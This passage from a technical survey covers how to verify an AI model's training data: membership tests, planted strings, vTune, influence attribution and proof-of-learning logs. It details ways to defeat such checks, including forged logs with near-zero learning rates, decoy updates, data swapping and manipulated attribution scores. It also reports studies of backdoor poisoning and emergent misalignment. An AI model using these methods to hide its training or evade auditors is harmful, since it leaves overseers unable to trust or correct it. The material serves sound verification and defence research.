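The text x is fixed, and the probability is over the models that training without x could have produced. The accuser has only one model, does not know D₀, and could not afford to retrain on D₀ even if they knew it. Step 2 of the forum example instead estimated how this one model behaves on other texts.

A small example from the paper shows how far the measured false-positive rate can be from the true one. Suppose that half of all models trained without a text x would have a loss of 0 on it and the other half a loss of 1, and that every other text left out of training always has a loss of 1. A tester who treats any loss below 0.5 as proof that a text was used in training would measure a false-positive rate of zero on the other texts, but the true rate for x is one half.

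Better-matched comparison texts help only up to a point. Testers can compare texts from just before and just after the model's cut-off date, but this limits the test to recent material, which the developer may never have collected. Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts has a different problem, because publishing a text changes the rest of the internet. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still predict the published version better than the one about Leo Osborne, because its training data would include reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia articles about Harry Potter.

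Banaei and colleagues found a related effect in their re-run. Physics and computer science papers from arXiv that they had never inserted became more probable by 0.042 per token because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. This increase was larger than the 0.023 that insertion itself added to a paper. Similarly, a company that trained only on permitted security blogs might appear to have trained on the exploit forums.

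The argument is hard to answer for a closed model. It is weaker when the developer publishes its training recipe and data, because someone else can then train a close substitute for the missing model. Banaei and colleagues found that using an official run with a different data order as the reference kept 92% of the advantage over chance achieved with the exact reference. But *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) identifies the need to retrain models as the main obstacle to using such tests routinely.

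### Planting random strings

A website owner can avoid the problem by planting a randomly chosen string. Suppose the owner of one of the flagged forums generates 1,000 random strings of the same length, picks one at random, hides it in the code of the forum's pages, and keeps the other 999 secret. When the company releases its model, a tester calculates its loss on each of the 1,000 strings. If the model did not train on the planted string, that string is no different from the rest and has a one in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. If the planted string does have the lowest loss, p = 0.001.

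Zhang and colleagues prove the general rule. If the owner draws the string uniformly from a set 𝒳, and the tester makes an accusation whenever the string ranks among the k lowest losses, then

FPR ≤ k / |𝒳|

The bound holds for any model, however the developer trained it, as long as the training was independent of the draw. Nobody has to know the training data or train a second model. The string must be meaningless so that people don't quote it elsewhere, as they did with text from Harry Potter.

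A verifier who checks all 200 websites on the flagged list needs a lower false-alarm rate for each site. With 1,000 strings for each site, an innocent company would have up to a 20% chance of at least one false alarm. With 100,000 strings for each site, the chance falls to at most 0.2%, and the only extra work is calculating more losses.

The main limitation is that the owner has to plant the string before the developer collects the page, so the method cannot show whether a model was trained on data collected earlier. A developer could also strip hidden text from the forum's pages and keep the posts, in which case failing to detect the string would not be evidence that the developer had excluded the forum.

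Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. A publisher can watermark its text by using a secret key to favour certain words, then look for the same preference in the model's output. They cite work that detects such a watermark when 5% of the training text carries it, but a single forum would make up a far smaller share of a modern training set. An accuser can also get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt, which would be nearly impossible by chance. Failing to extract a text, however, is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored as most likely to be training data for one model, and 713 of them were. They could not extract any of those 713 with meaningful probability, and even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

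Planted text works especially well when the verifier supplies the data. Companies such as OpenAI offer fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a customer's examples, and a dishonest provider could save money by skipping the work. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for this called vTune. The customer modifies a few examples, usually 0.5% of the dataset, by adding a trigger phrase to the end of each prompt and an unlikely "signature" phrase to the start of each answer. After training, the customer sends prompts with the trigger and counts how often the signature appears. A model that never trained on the examples has almost no chance of producing it.

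Across seven datasets, the p-values ranged from about 10⁻³³ to 10⁻⁴⁵. Two OpenAI models, fine-tuned on 1,500 examples through the company's public service, produced the signature every time. *vTune* (Zhang, Potti and Goldblum, 2024), a short version of the work, reports a typical cost of one to three dollars. A provider could try to train only on the planted examples, but it would first have to find them. GPT-4o, when asked to look for them, found them only in a dataset of 100 examples, ten of which were planted. A provider that instead trained on a random part of a 10,000-example dataset would need to use about half of it to have an even chance of passing a test that requires half the signatures.

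vTune can catch a provider that skips most of the training, but it can't show what else the provider trained on. A failed test also doesn't prove that the provider skipped training. After honest training on a set of Japanese news articles, Llama 2 7B produced the signature for only 36% of the triggers. In another experiment, one or two planted examples were too few for the model to learn the signature.

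### Comparing a model with its training order

Trainers usually shuffle their data, which supplies another source of randomness that a tester can use without planting anything. Models tend to remember recent examples better than early ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, turned this tendency into a test for whether one model derives from another:

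1. Take a random sample of training examples from the first model, along with their positions in its training order.
2. Calculate the log-probability that the suspect model gives to each example, and subtract that of an unrelated reference model.
3. Rank the examples by this score and by position, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

If the suspect model is unconnected to the training run, it is independent of the shuffle, so the expected correlation is zero and the p-value is exact, whatever the examples are about. The correlations are typically only 0.001 to 0.1, but a large sample makes them clear. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, and got p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six.

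One of their results suggests that EleutherAI's documentation is wrong about the training data of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that researchers had used for years to study training. The documentation lists the model as trained on the Pile with duplicates removed, but the model's scores followed the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

If the company in the running example had secretly started from Pythia's weights, a verifier could also detect this by running the test with Pythia's public training order. Further training weakens the signal but doesn't necessarily remove it. An OLMo model was trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after its first pass over the data, and the test still detected the order of that first pass (p < 10⁻⁴), though it needed 256 million tokens of queries.

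For most commercial models, only the developer knows the order of the training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose it for part of the data, such as Wikipedia. But a developer that writes down the order after training could fake a correlation by sorting the examples by the finished model's scores. A verifier would therefore want the developer to commit to the order before training.

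### What a negative result is worth

A positive result from a sound test can support a claim that particular data was used in training, or refute a claim that it was excluded. The developer may still contest the result. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) studies how a model owner could do this, for example by forging a training log.

A negative result is usually much weaker evidence for an exclusion claim than a positive result is against it. Suppose a verifier initially believes there is a 50% chance that the company trained on a certain forum post, and uses the test that catches 3.8% of training documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. A positive result would raise the probability to 79%, but a negative result would lower it only to 49.3%. With the collection test, which has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a negative result would lower an initial 50% to about 17%.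 But that power was measured in an experiment with well-matched documents, inserted word for word near the end of training.

Data that a model trained on only once is hard to detect. When Banaei and colleagues inserted papers up to 32 times, the effect grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies, and the test needed between four and eight copies to catch most papers at a 1% false-positive rate. For one model tested by Hayes and colleagues, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass over the data to 0.797 after ten. Many developers remove duplicates to make training more efficient, which also makes each source harder to detect.

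Later training weakens the traces. Documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage. The fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a model into an assistant weakened the traces much less, leaving 89% of the average effect. A verifier with the checkpoints could look for memorization soon after each batch, as Choi and colleagues propose, but an outsider with only the finished model cannot.

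Paraphrase may be the easiest way to hide a source. According to *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), a reworded text can keep the sensitive information without matching the original string. The company could have another model rewrite every forum post and train on the results. The trained model could learn the exploits while its loss on the original posts barely changed, and the rewriting would have removed any planted strings.

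## Tracing a model's behaviour back to training examples

A verifier with the training data can use training-data attribution to try to identify which examples made the model behave as it does, which text matching with OLMoTrace cannot settle. The aim is to find how the model would differ if the trainer had trained it again, leaving out any one example. Measuring this directly would take one training run per example, so attribution methods estimate it from the run that took place.

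### The influence function

Consider a model whose only weight is the mean of its training data, 1, 2 and 9. The mean is 4, and without the 9 it would be 1.5. To estimate this change without recomputing the mean, attach an adjustable weight w to the 9:

m(w) = (1 + 2 + 9w) / (2 + w)

Setting w to 1 includes the 9, and setting it to 0 removes it. At w = 1, the mean changes at a rate of 5/3 per unit of w. If that rate held down to w = 0, the mean would fall by 1.67, to 2.33. The true fall is larger, 2.5, because the rate rises as w shrinks. This first-order estimate has the right direction and two-thirds of the right size.

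Koh and Liang brought the same idea to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of a training example z on a query z′, such as a sentence the model has produced, as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- **∇L(z)** is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which gives the strength and direction of its pull on the weights.
- **H**, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average training loss, meaning how fast its gradient changes as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse turns the lost pull of z into an estimate of how far the weights would shift.
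- **∇L(z′)ᵀ** turns that shift into a change in the loss on the query.

Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the predicted rise in the query's loss if z were removed. In the example with the mean, let the loss on a number z be ½(m − z)². The gradient for 9 is then 4 − 9 = −5 and H is 1, so the predicted shift in the weight from removing the 9 is −5/3, as before.

The formula assumes that training stopped at a true minimum, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. Neural networks usually violate both conditions. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the standard fixes make the formula computable, but that it then no longer estimates the effect of leaving an example out of training.

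### Scaling it to language models

For a model with 124 million weights, H would have about 15 quadrillion entries. The simplest shortcut ignores curvature and compares the two gradients directly. EK-FAC approximates H separately for each layer, using much smaller matrices. TrackStar compresses each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which shortens it while roughly preserving how similar it is to other gradients. It then estimates curvature from the compressed gradients. An investigator can store these and search them for every new query.

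Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid the Hessian. They treat the whole training run as one long function of the weights attached to the examples, and differentiate it:

1. Start from the final model and calculate how the query's loss depends on its weights.
2. Step back through the run one update at a time, loading or recomputing the saved state and the batch for each update.
3. At each step, record how much each example in the batch affected the query's loss through that update.
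4. Add up the contributions.

The result is the exact slope, like the 5/3 above, but using it to predict the effect of removing an example still gives only a first-order estimate. The method needs the state at every step, so a verifier could use it only with a very detailed training transcript.

### How well the estimates match retraining

Researchers test attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score. They remove a random subset of the training data, often 1%, retrain the model, and measure the change in its loss on a query. After repeating this for many subsets, they calculate the rank correlation between the changes the method predicted and the changes they measured. A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means its order had no correlation with the actual one.

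Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, compared four methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using 50 queries and 400 retrained models:

| Method | What it uses | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the run, with curvature held constant in each | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | One checkpoint | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | One checkpoint and compressed gradients | 0.18 |

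Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, reached 0.97 on Gemma-2B, while the older methods they tried did no better than guessing. Gemma-2B has about two billion weights, and they fine-tuned it on instructions using small add-on matrices. MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed, and each query takes three to five times as much computation as the training. At that rate, one query about a model that cost $10 million to train would cost $30 million to $50 million.

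Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to share the computation across many questions. They fine-tuned a 92-million-weight model on 2,048 passages, about a million tokens, and asked 500 questions about the model. The exact method, run separately for each question, scored 0.995. Their best method scored 0.55 with 100 backward passes through training, each covering a mixture of questions, and 0.39 with 50.

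All of these language-model results concern fine-tuning, so they do not cover the data used to train the starting weights. Exact attribution also requires that small changes in the data change the trained model smoothly, which is often not the case with standard training recipes. Ilyas and Engstrom can usually fix this by adjusting the recipe, but a verifier cannot change the recipe of a finished run.

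### Predicting the effect of removing a whole source

A verifier would usually want to know the effect of an entire website. Most methods estimate this by adding up the scores of its pages, which can be very inaccurate. In the example with the mean, the numbers 1, 2 and 9 have a mean of 4. Removing only the 2 raises the mean by 1, and removing only the 9 lowers it by 2.5. Adding these exact effects predicts a mean of 2.5 after removing both numbers, but the actual mean would be 1.

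*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) addresses this problem by including higher-order terms, which describe how the slope itself changes and how examples interact. For the removal of the 9, a second-order term would improve the estimate from 2.33 to 1.78, and a third-order term would bring it to 1.59. A large dataset has too many such terms to store, so Gunn runs training many times with the example weights replaced by random directions and keeps a compressed summary. An investigator can later choose any small set of examples and any question about the model, and get a prediction without retraining.

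Gunn proves a bound on the error, provided that the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, a condition called stability. The number of modified training runs needed grows with 1/ε², where ε sets the size of the error. With the constants in the proof, an ε of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure would take about 80,000 runs, though such constants are often far larger than needed in practice. In the experiment, Gunn used 500 runs to predict how well microgpt, a tiny model trained for 1,000 steps on a list of names, would handle "max" if the 18 names containing an "x" had been left out. Higher-order terms clearly improved the prediction. Gunn did not measure how stability changes with the size of the model or dataset, so it's unclear whether the method would work for a large language model.

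### Influential examples are often not the obvious ones

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high-scoring training text is relevant when a model is trained from scratch. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For queries that only the model trained on the full data got right, they examined the ten highest-scoring sentences. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of these sentences contained it. For facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital, at most 35% mentioned both parts of the fact, and many of the others mentioned only one.

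The retraining results matter more for exclusion claims. The researchers removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both parts of a fact, along with mentions of the less common names on their own. Accuracy on facts the data supported fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% in one corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% in another. Some supporting text probably escaped the filter, and models can also guess from related facts. Either way, a model can train on a source and behave almost the same as it would have without it.

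Repetition makes individual sources harder to find. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned the four-billion-weight model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share that a method called TRAK recovered fell from about 90% to below 10%. The share recovered by another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Keyword search did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

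Part of the trouble is that the usual loss has almost no gradient on a word the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives the right word a probability of 0.99, the gradient is a hundredth of what it would be under an alternative loss that Yu and colleagues recommend. Once a model has learned a fact well, the words that taught it the fact therefore count for little. Switching to the alternative loss and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points. But recovering all 50 documents that state a fact is a different task from predicting the effect of removing one. If the other 49 remain, the true effect may be close to zero.

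### Why scores cannot verify an exclusion claim

An attribution method ranks only the examples it receives, so if the company in the running example trained on the exploit forums and left them out of the disclosed corpus, no forum page would appear in the ranking. The verifier could not treat the lack of a convincing source as proof of hidden data, because these methods often fail to find the right source even when the corpus is complete.

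Scoring the forum pages separately would not show whether the company trained on them, because the influence formula can be applied to any text, whether or not the trainer used it. In the example with the mean, the formula predicts that removing the number 12 would lower the mean by 2.67, even though 12 is not in the data. A high score for a forum post would show that training on it would affect the behaviour in question, which is likely for any relevant post. A membership test addresses whether the company did train on it.

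A dishonest trainer can also manipulate the scores. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, assume that the data is fixed and that someone calculates the scores honestly, but that the trainer chooses the weights to change the scores. Their attack searches near the honest model for weights that rank a chosen example highly while keeping the model accurate. They tested it on small image classifiers, training only the last layer. The attack moved randomly chosen images to first place in 64% to 88% of attempts and reduced accuracy by at most three percentage points.

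The company would want forum pages to rank low, and it could try to push them down by raising harmless pages above them. Yadav and colleagues did not test this on language models, and they prove that some examples resist manipulation. They argue that nobody could detect the attack without access to the training process or its logs. A verifier who relied on attribution would therefore first have to establish that the weights came from honest training, which is much of what the verifier wanted to know.

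Even if the trainer is honest, the people who supply the data can distort the ranking. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studied suppliers who earn money when their examples rank among the most influential. One attack slightly alters each example so that an earlier version of the model predicts it less accurately, because unusual examples tend to get high scores. This raised a supplier's share of the top places from 1.0% to 6.3% on a set of handwritten digits, and from 0.35% to 0.92% on a small model trained on Shakespeare.

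### Finding suspects in a disclosed corpus

Attribution is more useful when the trainer has disclosed the corpus and the verifier has already seen the model do something odd. Suppose the model writes an exploit that its declared sources don't seem to explain. The verifier could rank the declared documents by their influence on that output and read the top few hundred. This might reveal forum posts copied to another site, or rewritten versions of them that a search for the original wording would miss.

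Quirke and colleagues tried something similar with a model with seven billion weights, whose developers had filtered out dangerous biological knowledge before training. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly material that restored some of this knowledge, and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its score on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% raised the model's loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. They also describe work by Jaburi and colleagues on emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Removing the examples that attribution identified as responsible reduced the bad behaviour at least as much as removing harmful data with a specialised classifier.

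Researchers can test a tracing method by planting bad examples in the training data and checking whether the method finds them. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mixed a small number of bad examples into the fine-tuning data of three models with seven or eight billion weights. Some taught the models to give harmful answers, and others installed a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Among its 100 highest-ranked examples, the best older method found around 50 that taught harmful answers but fewer than ten that installed the backdoor. The researchers' own method, RepT, found at least 98 in each case.

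RepT compares the model's internal activity at the end of two prompts, along with the gradient at the first word of each answer. It looks for examples that the model processes similarly and does not try to predict the result of retraining. This suits tracing backdoors, because the poisoned examples share a trigger with the prompt under investigation. However, the verifier must already have a prompt that sets off the backdoor.

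Pre-training data would be much harder to search. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that 2,500 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens left a weak backdoor in a model with four billion weights. The backdoor fired on 1.4% of prompts containing the trigger. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, one in 40,000 documents would be poisoned.

The cause may also be a combination of examples. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that some poisoned examples did not reliably teach a model a backdoor on their own, but did when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The clean examples taught the model to limit the bad behaviour to inputs with the trigger. A verifier who scored each example separately could wrongly judge the poisoned ones harmless, so it is safer to remove the suspect examples as a group and retrain, at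 least where the model is small enough for that to be practical.

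## Re-running logged training, and how a log can be faked

A ranking of influential documents means little unless the released weights came from the declared data. A verifier with the training transcript can check this by replaying the training between checkpoints. If every stretch replayed exactly, starting from random weights, there would be almost no room for undeclared data. In practice, the verifier has to tolerate some reproduction error and can usually replay only part of the run, and a forger can exploit both limits.

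### What the trainer logs and the verifier replays

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned replay into a protocol. During training, the trainer records:

- the weights after every k steps;
- which examples went into each batch;
- a hash of each batch's data;
- the settings, such as the learning rate, which scales the size of each step.

The trainer encrypts this log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. The trainer can keep the data until the verifier asks for particular batches, since the hashes already commit the trainer to them.

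The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the trainer says they were random, the verifier runs a statistical test that compares each layer's weights with the distribution they supposedly came from. In the experiments, a small network failed this test after seven training steps on average, and a larger one failed after a single step. A trainer who started from an existing model has to supply a log for that model too, and so on back to a random start. This rule is aimed at people who steal models, but it would also stop a company from leaving out an earlier training run on data from the exploit forums.

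Next, the verifier goes through the log one epoch (one pass over the training data) at a time. It measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints, picks the Q largest moves in each epoch, and replays those. A stretch passes if

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where W′ₜ₊ₖ is the verifier's result, Wₜ₊ₖ is the logged checkpoint, d is a measure of distance and δ is the tolerance. The tolerance has to exceed the reproduction error of honest training. It also has to be well below the distance between two models that started from different random weights and saw the data in different orders, because a log that is off by that much shows no connection between the checkpoints.

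Jia and colleagues measured both quantities on image classifiers. They trained ResNet-20, a network with about 270,000 weights, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Each run took 78,000 steps (200 epochs of 390). When they replayed the ResNet-20 run one step at a time, the largest reproduction error was about 0.1% of the distance between unrelated models. Repeating the whole run from the start, with the same data in the same order, gave an error of 95.5% of that distance. Deterministic software settings reduced this to 57%, but they slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and did not help on ResNet-50.

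### What replay costs

Frequent checkpoints keep the error small, but the trainer has to store them. Many trainers already save one per epoch, and Jia and colleagues found that this kept the error well below the distance between unrelated models. If the checkpoints are a full epoch apart, though, replaying one stretch per epoch means repeating the entire run. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the verifier could replay one stretch per epoch using 2.6% of the computation that training took, but the trainer would have to keep 7,800 checkpoints instead of 200.

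Saving checkpoints this often takes little storage for ResNet-20. For the GPT-2 run by Choi and colleagues, saving the weights every ten steps would produce 1,800 checkpoints of about half a gigabyte each, or about 900 gigabytes, not including the optimizer state. Jia and colleagues halve the storage by saving each number in 16 bits instead of 32. They could not replace the checkpoints with hashes, because a replay that differs by one rounding error has a completely different hash.

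Replay also reveals data. If the verifier replays Q stretches of k steps in each epoch of S steps, then over E epochs it sees an expected share of the dataset equal to

1 − (1 − Qk/S)ᴱ

Re-running one ten-step stretch per epoch over 200 epochs reveals 99.4% of the images to the verifier. For a language model trained in a single pass over its data, the same check would reveal only 2.6%. That suits a company with trade secrets, but the verifier would need another way to search the remaining 97.4% of the declared text for flagged pages.

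### A defence against thieves

Jia and colleagues designed the protocol mainly for ownership disputes, but also for checking work that a model's owner had outsourced to untrusted computers. In an ownership dispute, someone steals a model's weights and claims to have trained it, and a court or patent office has to decide who is telling the truth. The thief has the final weights and perhaps the dataset, but lacks the intermediate checkpoints and the order of the batches. Under the paper's definition, a forged log counts as a successful attack only if producing it takes fewer resources than training the model would have, because a thief who has to use as many resources as the owner gains nothing from the theft.

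A trainer who lies about data is a different kind of opponent. The company in the running example has every true checkpoint and has already done the training, and it might be willing to run more computation to hide a source. Jia and colleagues conjecture that reconstructing a training run backwards from its final weights always takes at least as much computation as training. Even if that is true, it does not hinder a company that already has the records of the real run.

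Checking the largest updates also makes most sense against someone who has stolen a model's weights. The crudest forgery is to train a new model for a few steps, jump to the stolen weights, and train a little more. The log then contains one false step among thousands. In the tests, the jump was much larger than any honest update, so replaying the largest step in each epoch would find it. Replaying the same number of steps chosen at random would find it with a probability of 1 in 390. Jia and colleagues recognised that a forger who knew Q, the number of steps checked per epoch, could add Q genuine but oversized updates to each epoch so that the verifier would replay those instead of the jump. To counter this, they suggested a larger Q, some extra random checks, or periodic tests of the model's accuracy.

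### Forged logs in which nothing is learned

The tolerance is easier to exploit. Suppose a model has one weight, with a claimed starting value of 0 and a released value of 1, and the tolerance δ is 0.01. A forger writes a log of 200 stretches between checkpoints, with the weight rising by 0.005 in each, and lists data on which the gradient is almost zero. When the verifier replays any stretch, the weight hardly moves, so it ends about 0.005 from the next checkpoint, within the tolerance. Every stretch passes, even though training on the listed data would never have moved the weight from 0 to 1.

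Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, built forgeries on this principle. They spaced false checkpoints evenly between a starting point and the stolen weights, then altered the training images, too slightly for the eye to notice, until the gradients nearly vanished. To get around the test of the starting weights, they drew random numbers from the permitted distribution and assigned the largest to the position of the largest stolen weight, the second largest to the second, and so on. This put the starting point close to the stolen weights, and it still passed because the test checks only the distribution of the numbers.

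Altering the images takes work, so each false step cost more than an honest one. The forgery had to be long enough for the gaps between checkpoints to fit within the tolerance, and short enough to take less time than training. Zhang and colleagues found a workable range on all three datasets they tried, both when they altered one batch at a time and when they altered a whole stretch of 100 batches together:

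| Model and data | Steps in the honest run | Workable length, one batch at a time | Workable length, whole stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300 to 1,700 | 1,500 to 4,000 |
| ResNet-18, ten classes of ImageNet | 20,200 | 500 to 3,000 | 500 to 18,000 |

The upper limits matter only to a thief who wants to save money. A trainer hiding a source could ignore them.

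In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two halves, trained a model on one, and forged a log that used only the other. The log passed even though the model had never trained on any of the images in it, which makes this the paper's most worrying result for data verification.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, tried to reproduce these attacks and found them limited. Zhang and colleagues also described a more ambitious attack, which alters one batch so that a single training step produces the stolen weights, but neither team could get it to work. Fang and colleagues note that a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers while an update to ResNet-20 has 270,000, so changing the image can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible updates.

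The attacks with near-zero gradients worked only when the checkpoints were far apart and the tolerance was generous. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues had used 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10% of the distance between unrelated models. When Fang and colleagues reduced both tenfold, the attack failed. The verifier should set these values, so it could have chosen stricter ones.

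Fang and colleagues then described a simpler attack that stricter values do not stop. The forger spaces the checkpoints evenly as before, but does not alter the data and declares a learning rate close to zero. The weights then barely change during replay on any data, even random numbers. Each checkpoint takes about one arithmetic operation per weight to forge, which is less than running the model once on an example. Fang and colleagues estimate that the earlier attack would need at least 43,100 such runs per checkpoint with ten rounds of image alteration and stretches of 100 steps. The new forgeries passed on both CIFAR datasets with a tolerance of 0.8% of the distance between unrelated models, even though the simulated verifier replayed every stretch.

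The company in the running example could use this attack to present its real model with a log that lists only permitted pages. This would be risky because a verifier who read the settings might wonder why the learning rate was almost zero. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) raise this point in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* and add that the forger has to know the tolerance in advance.

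### Decoy updates

Fang and colleagues also carried out the attack that Jia and colleagues had foreseen. At the start of each epoch, the forger takes Q genuine training steps with a very high learning rate, which makes them larger than any other updates in the epoch. The forger then fills in the remaining checkpoints with evenly spaced points leading to the next epoch's starting weights. The verifier replays the Q largest updates, which are the genuine ones, and finds nothing wrong.

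In the tests, the verifier replayed five moves per epoch (Q = 5), and all of them were decoys. Replaying more than five would have reached the false ones. With a checkpoint at every step, the forgery takes at most the equivalent of 1.04 runs of the model per step, compared with about three for honest training. The attack works only if the forger knows which moves the verifier will choose, so replaying stretches at random would prevent it, though a random check can miss a forgery confined to a few steps.

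### Repairs, and what nobody can prove

Zhang and colleagues suggest a tolerance that shrinks as training proceeds, because honest reproduction error is usually larger early in a run. They concede that a forger could respond by placing the later checkpoints closer together. Fang and colleagues propose a tolerance that depends on the size of the update. If g is the logged move and g′ is the replayed one, the verifier accepts only if

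‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

In the example with one weight, the logged move is 0.005 and the replayed move is nearly zero. The gap between them is far larger than the smaller move, so the verifier rejects the log. With α set to 1, the rule caught every attack that Fang and colleagues tried, including those by Zhang and colleagues.

However, an α of 1 requires only that the two moves point within 60 degrees of each other. This is enough to expose a log in which nothing is learned, but replacing a few examples in a large batch would turn the update by far less than 60 degrees, so the verifier would still need a strict limit on the absolute error.

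Fang and colleagues also want the trainer to commit to all the data when submitting the log, so that it cannot invent batches after learning which parts of training the verifier will replay. This helps against forgeries that need specially altered data, but not against the one that uses a near-zero learning rate, since it works with any data.

None of these repairs comes with a proof of security. Fang and colleagues identify three gaps:

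- **The best tolerance.** They prove that for each step there is a smallest tolerance that still accepts a chosen share of honest replays. Nobody knows how to calculate it, because the noise depends on the trainer's hardware and software.
- **A representative sample.** Checking part of a log is as good as checking all of it only if any false step would make some step in the sample fail. It is unknown how to choose such a sample.
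- **Shortcuts from the final weights.** It is also unknown whether someone with only the finished model could construct a completely valid log for less than the cost of training.

On the third gap, the experiments favour the model's owner. Fang and colleagues started a fresh network and tried a training step on each image in the dataset separately. None of these steps moved the network closer to the stolen weights, and the result was the same after 200 epochs of training. Artificial images created for the purpose also failed, because lowering the training loss tended to increase the distance from the target. These results would reassure an owner worried about thieves, but a dishonest trainer already has a valid path to the final weights and only has to misreport the data used along it.

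### Judging a log without seeing the data

*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) classifies forged logs by how the checkpoints were made and what was falsified. A forger may produce the checkpoints by running a doctored training process, or may invent them first and then look for a process that explains them. Either way, the forger may falsify the program or the data. The forgery that uses a near-zero learning rate, for example, combines invented checkpoints with a doctored program.

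Chang and colleagues also consider a forger who adds a hidden term to the loss to pull the weights towards the stolen model. Jia and colleagues had excluded this attack because the verifier would see the extra term, but Chang and colleagues assume that the trainer submits a runnable program that would take too much work to inspect or rewrite. That assumption may be too pessimistic for a regulator examining a few large companies.

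Their proposed check uses the checkpoints and the training program, but not the training data:

1. The verifier picks a stretch of the log and searches for a small set of artificial images that would move the weights in the same way. It repeats this for many stretches, improving the same set of images each time.
2. It trains three new models on the artificial images.
3. It tests the new models on real images. If several parties claim the same model, the verifier believes the one whose log produced the most accurate new models.

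The method assumes that honest checkpoints contain much more information about real data than invented ones do. Chang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three types of network, comparing each honest log with seven forged ones. With the largest artificial set they tried, 500 or 1,000 images, models from the honest log were always more accurate than those from the best forgery, by a factor of 1.07 to 1.41. With smaller sets, a forgery sometimes produced more accurate models. For the simplest network on CIFAR-10 with 100 artificial images, models from the honest log were only 0.54 times as accurate as those from the best forgery.

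The method compares rival claimants, so it sets no standard for how accurate the new models must be when there is only one log. It is also unsuited to exclusion claims. The verifier never examines the declared data, so a company could submit its true checkpoints, separately provide a false list of sources, and do as well as an honest trainer. Chang and colleagues say that applying the method to large language models would be difficult, because most techniques for creating the artificial data were designed for images and the computation would be heavy. They also leave for future work a strict proof that the verifier picks the right claimant.

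### Swapping the data in a genuine log

Data forging is the attack best suited to a dishonest trainer. The trainer keeps the true checkpoints but replaces the batches it wants to hide in the log with harmless ones that produce nearly the same updates, so the log contains no invented weights, unusual learning rate or jumps.

A model with one weight shows when this can work. Let the prediction be wx and the loss ½(wx − y)², so that the gradient is x(wx − y). Suppose the trainer used the example x = 2, y = 1 and wants to report x = 1, y = 2. At w = 0, the gradients are

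2 × (0 − 1) = −2 and 1 × (0 − 2) = −2

With a learning rate of 0.1, both examples move the weight from 0 to 0.2, and even an exact replay would not reveal the swap. At w = 1, the gradients are

2 × (2 − 1) = 2 and 1 × (1 − 2) = −1

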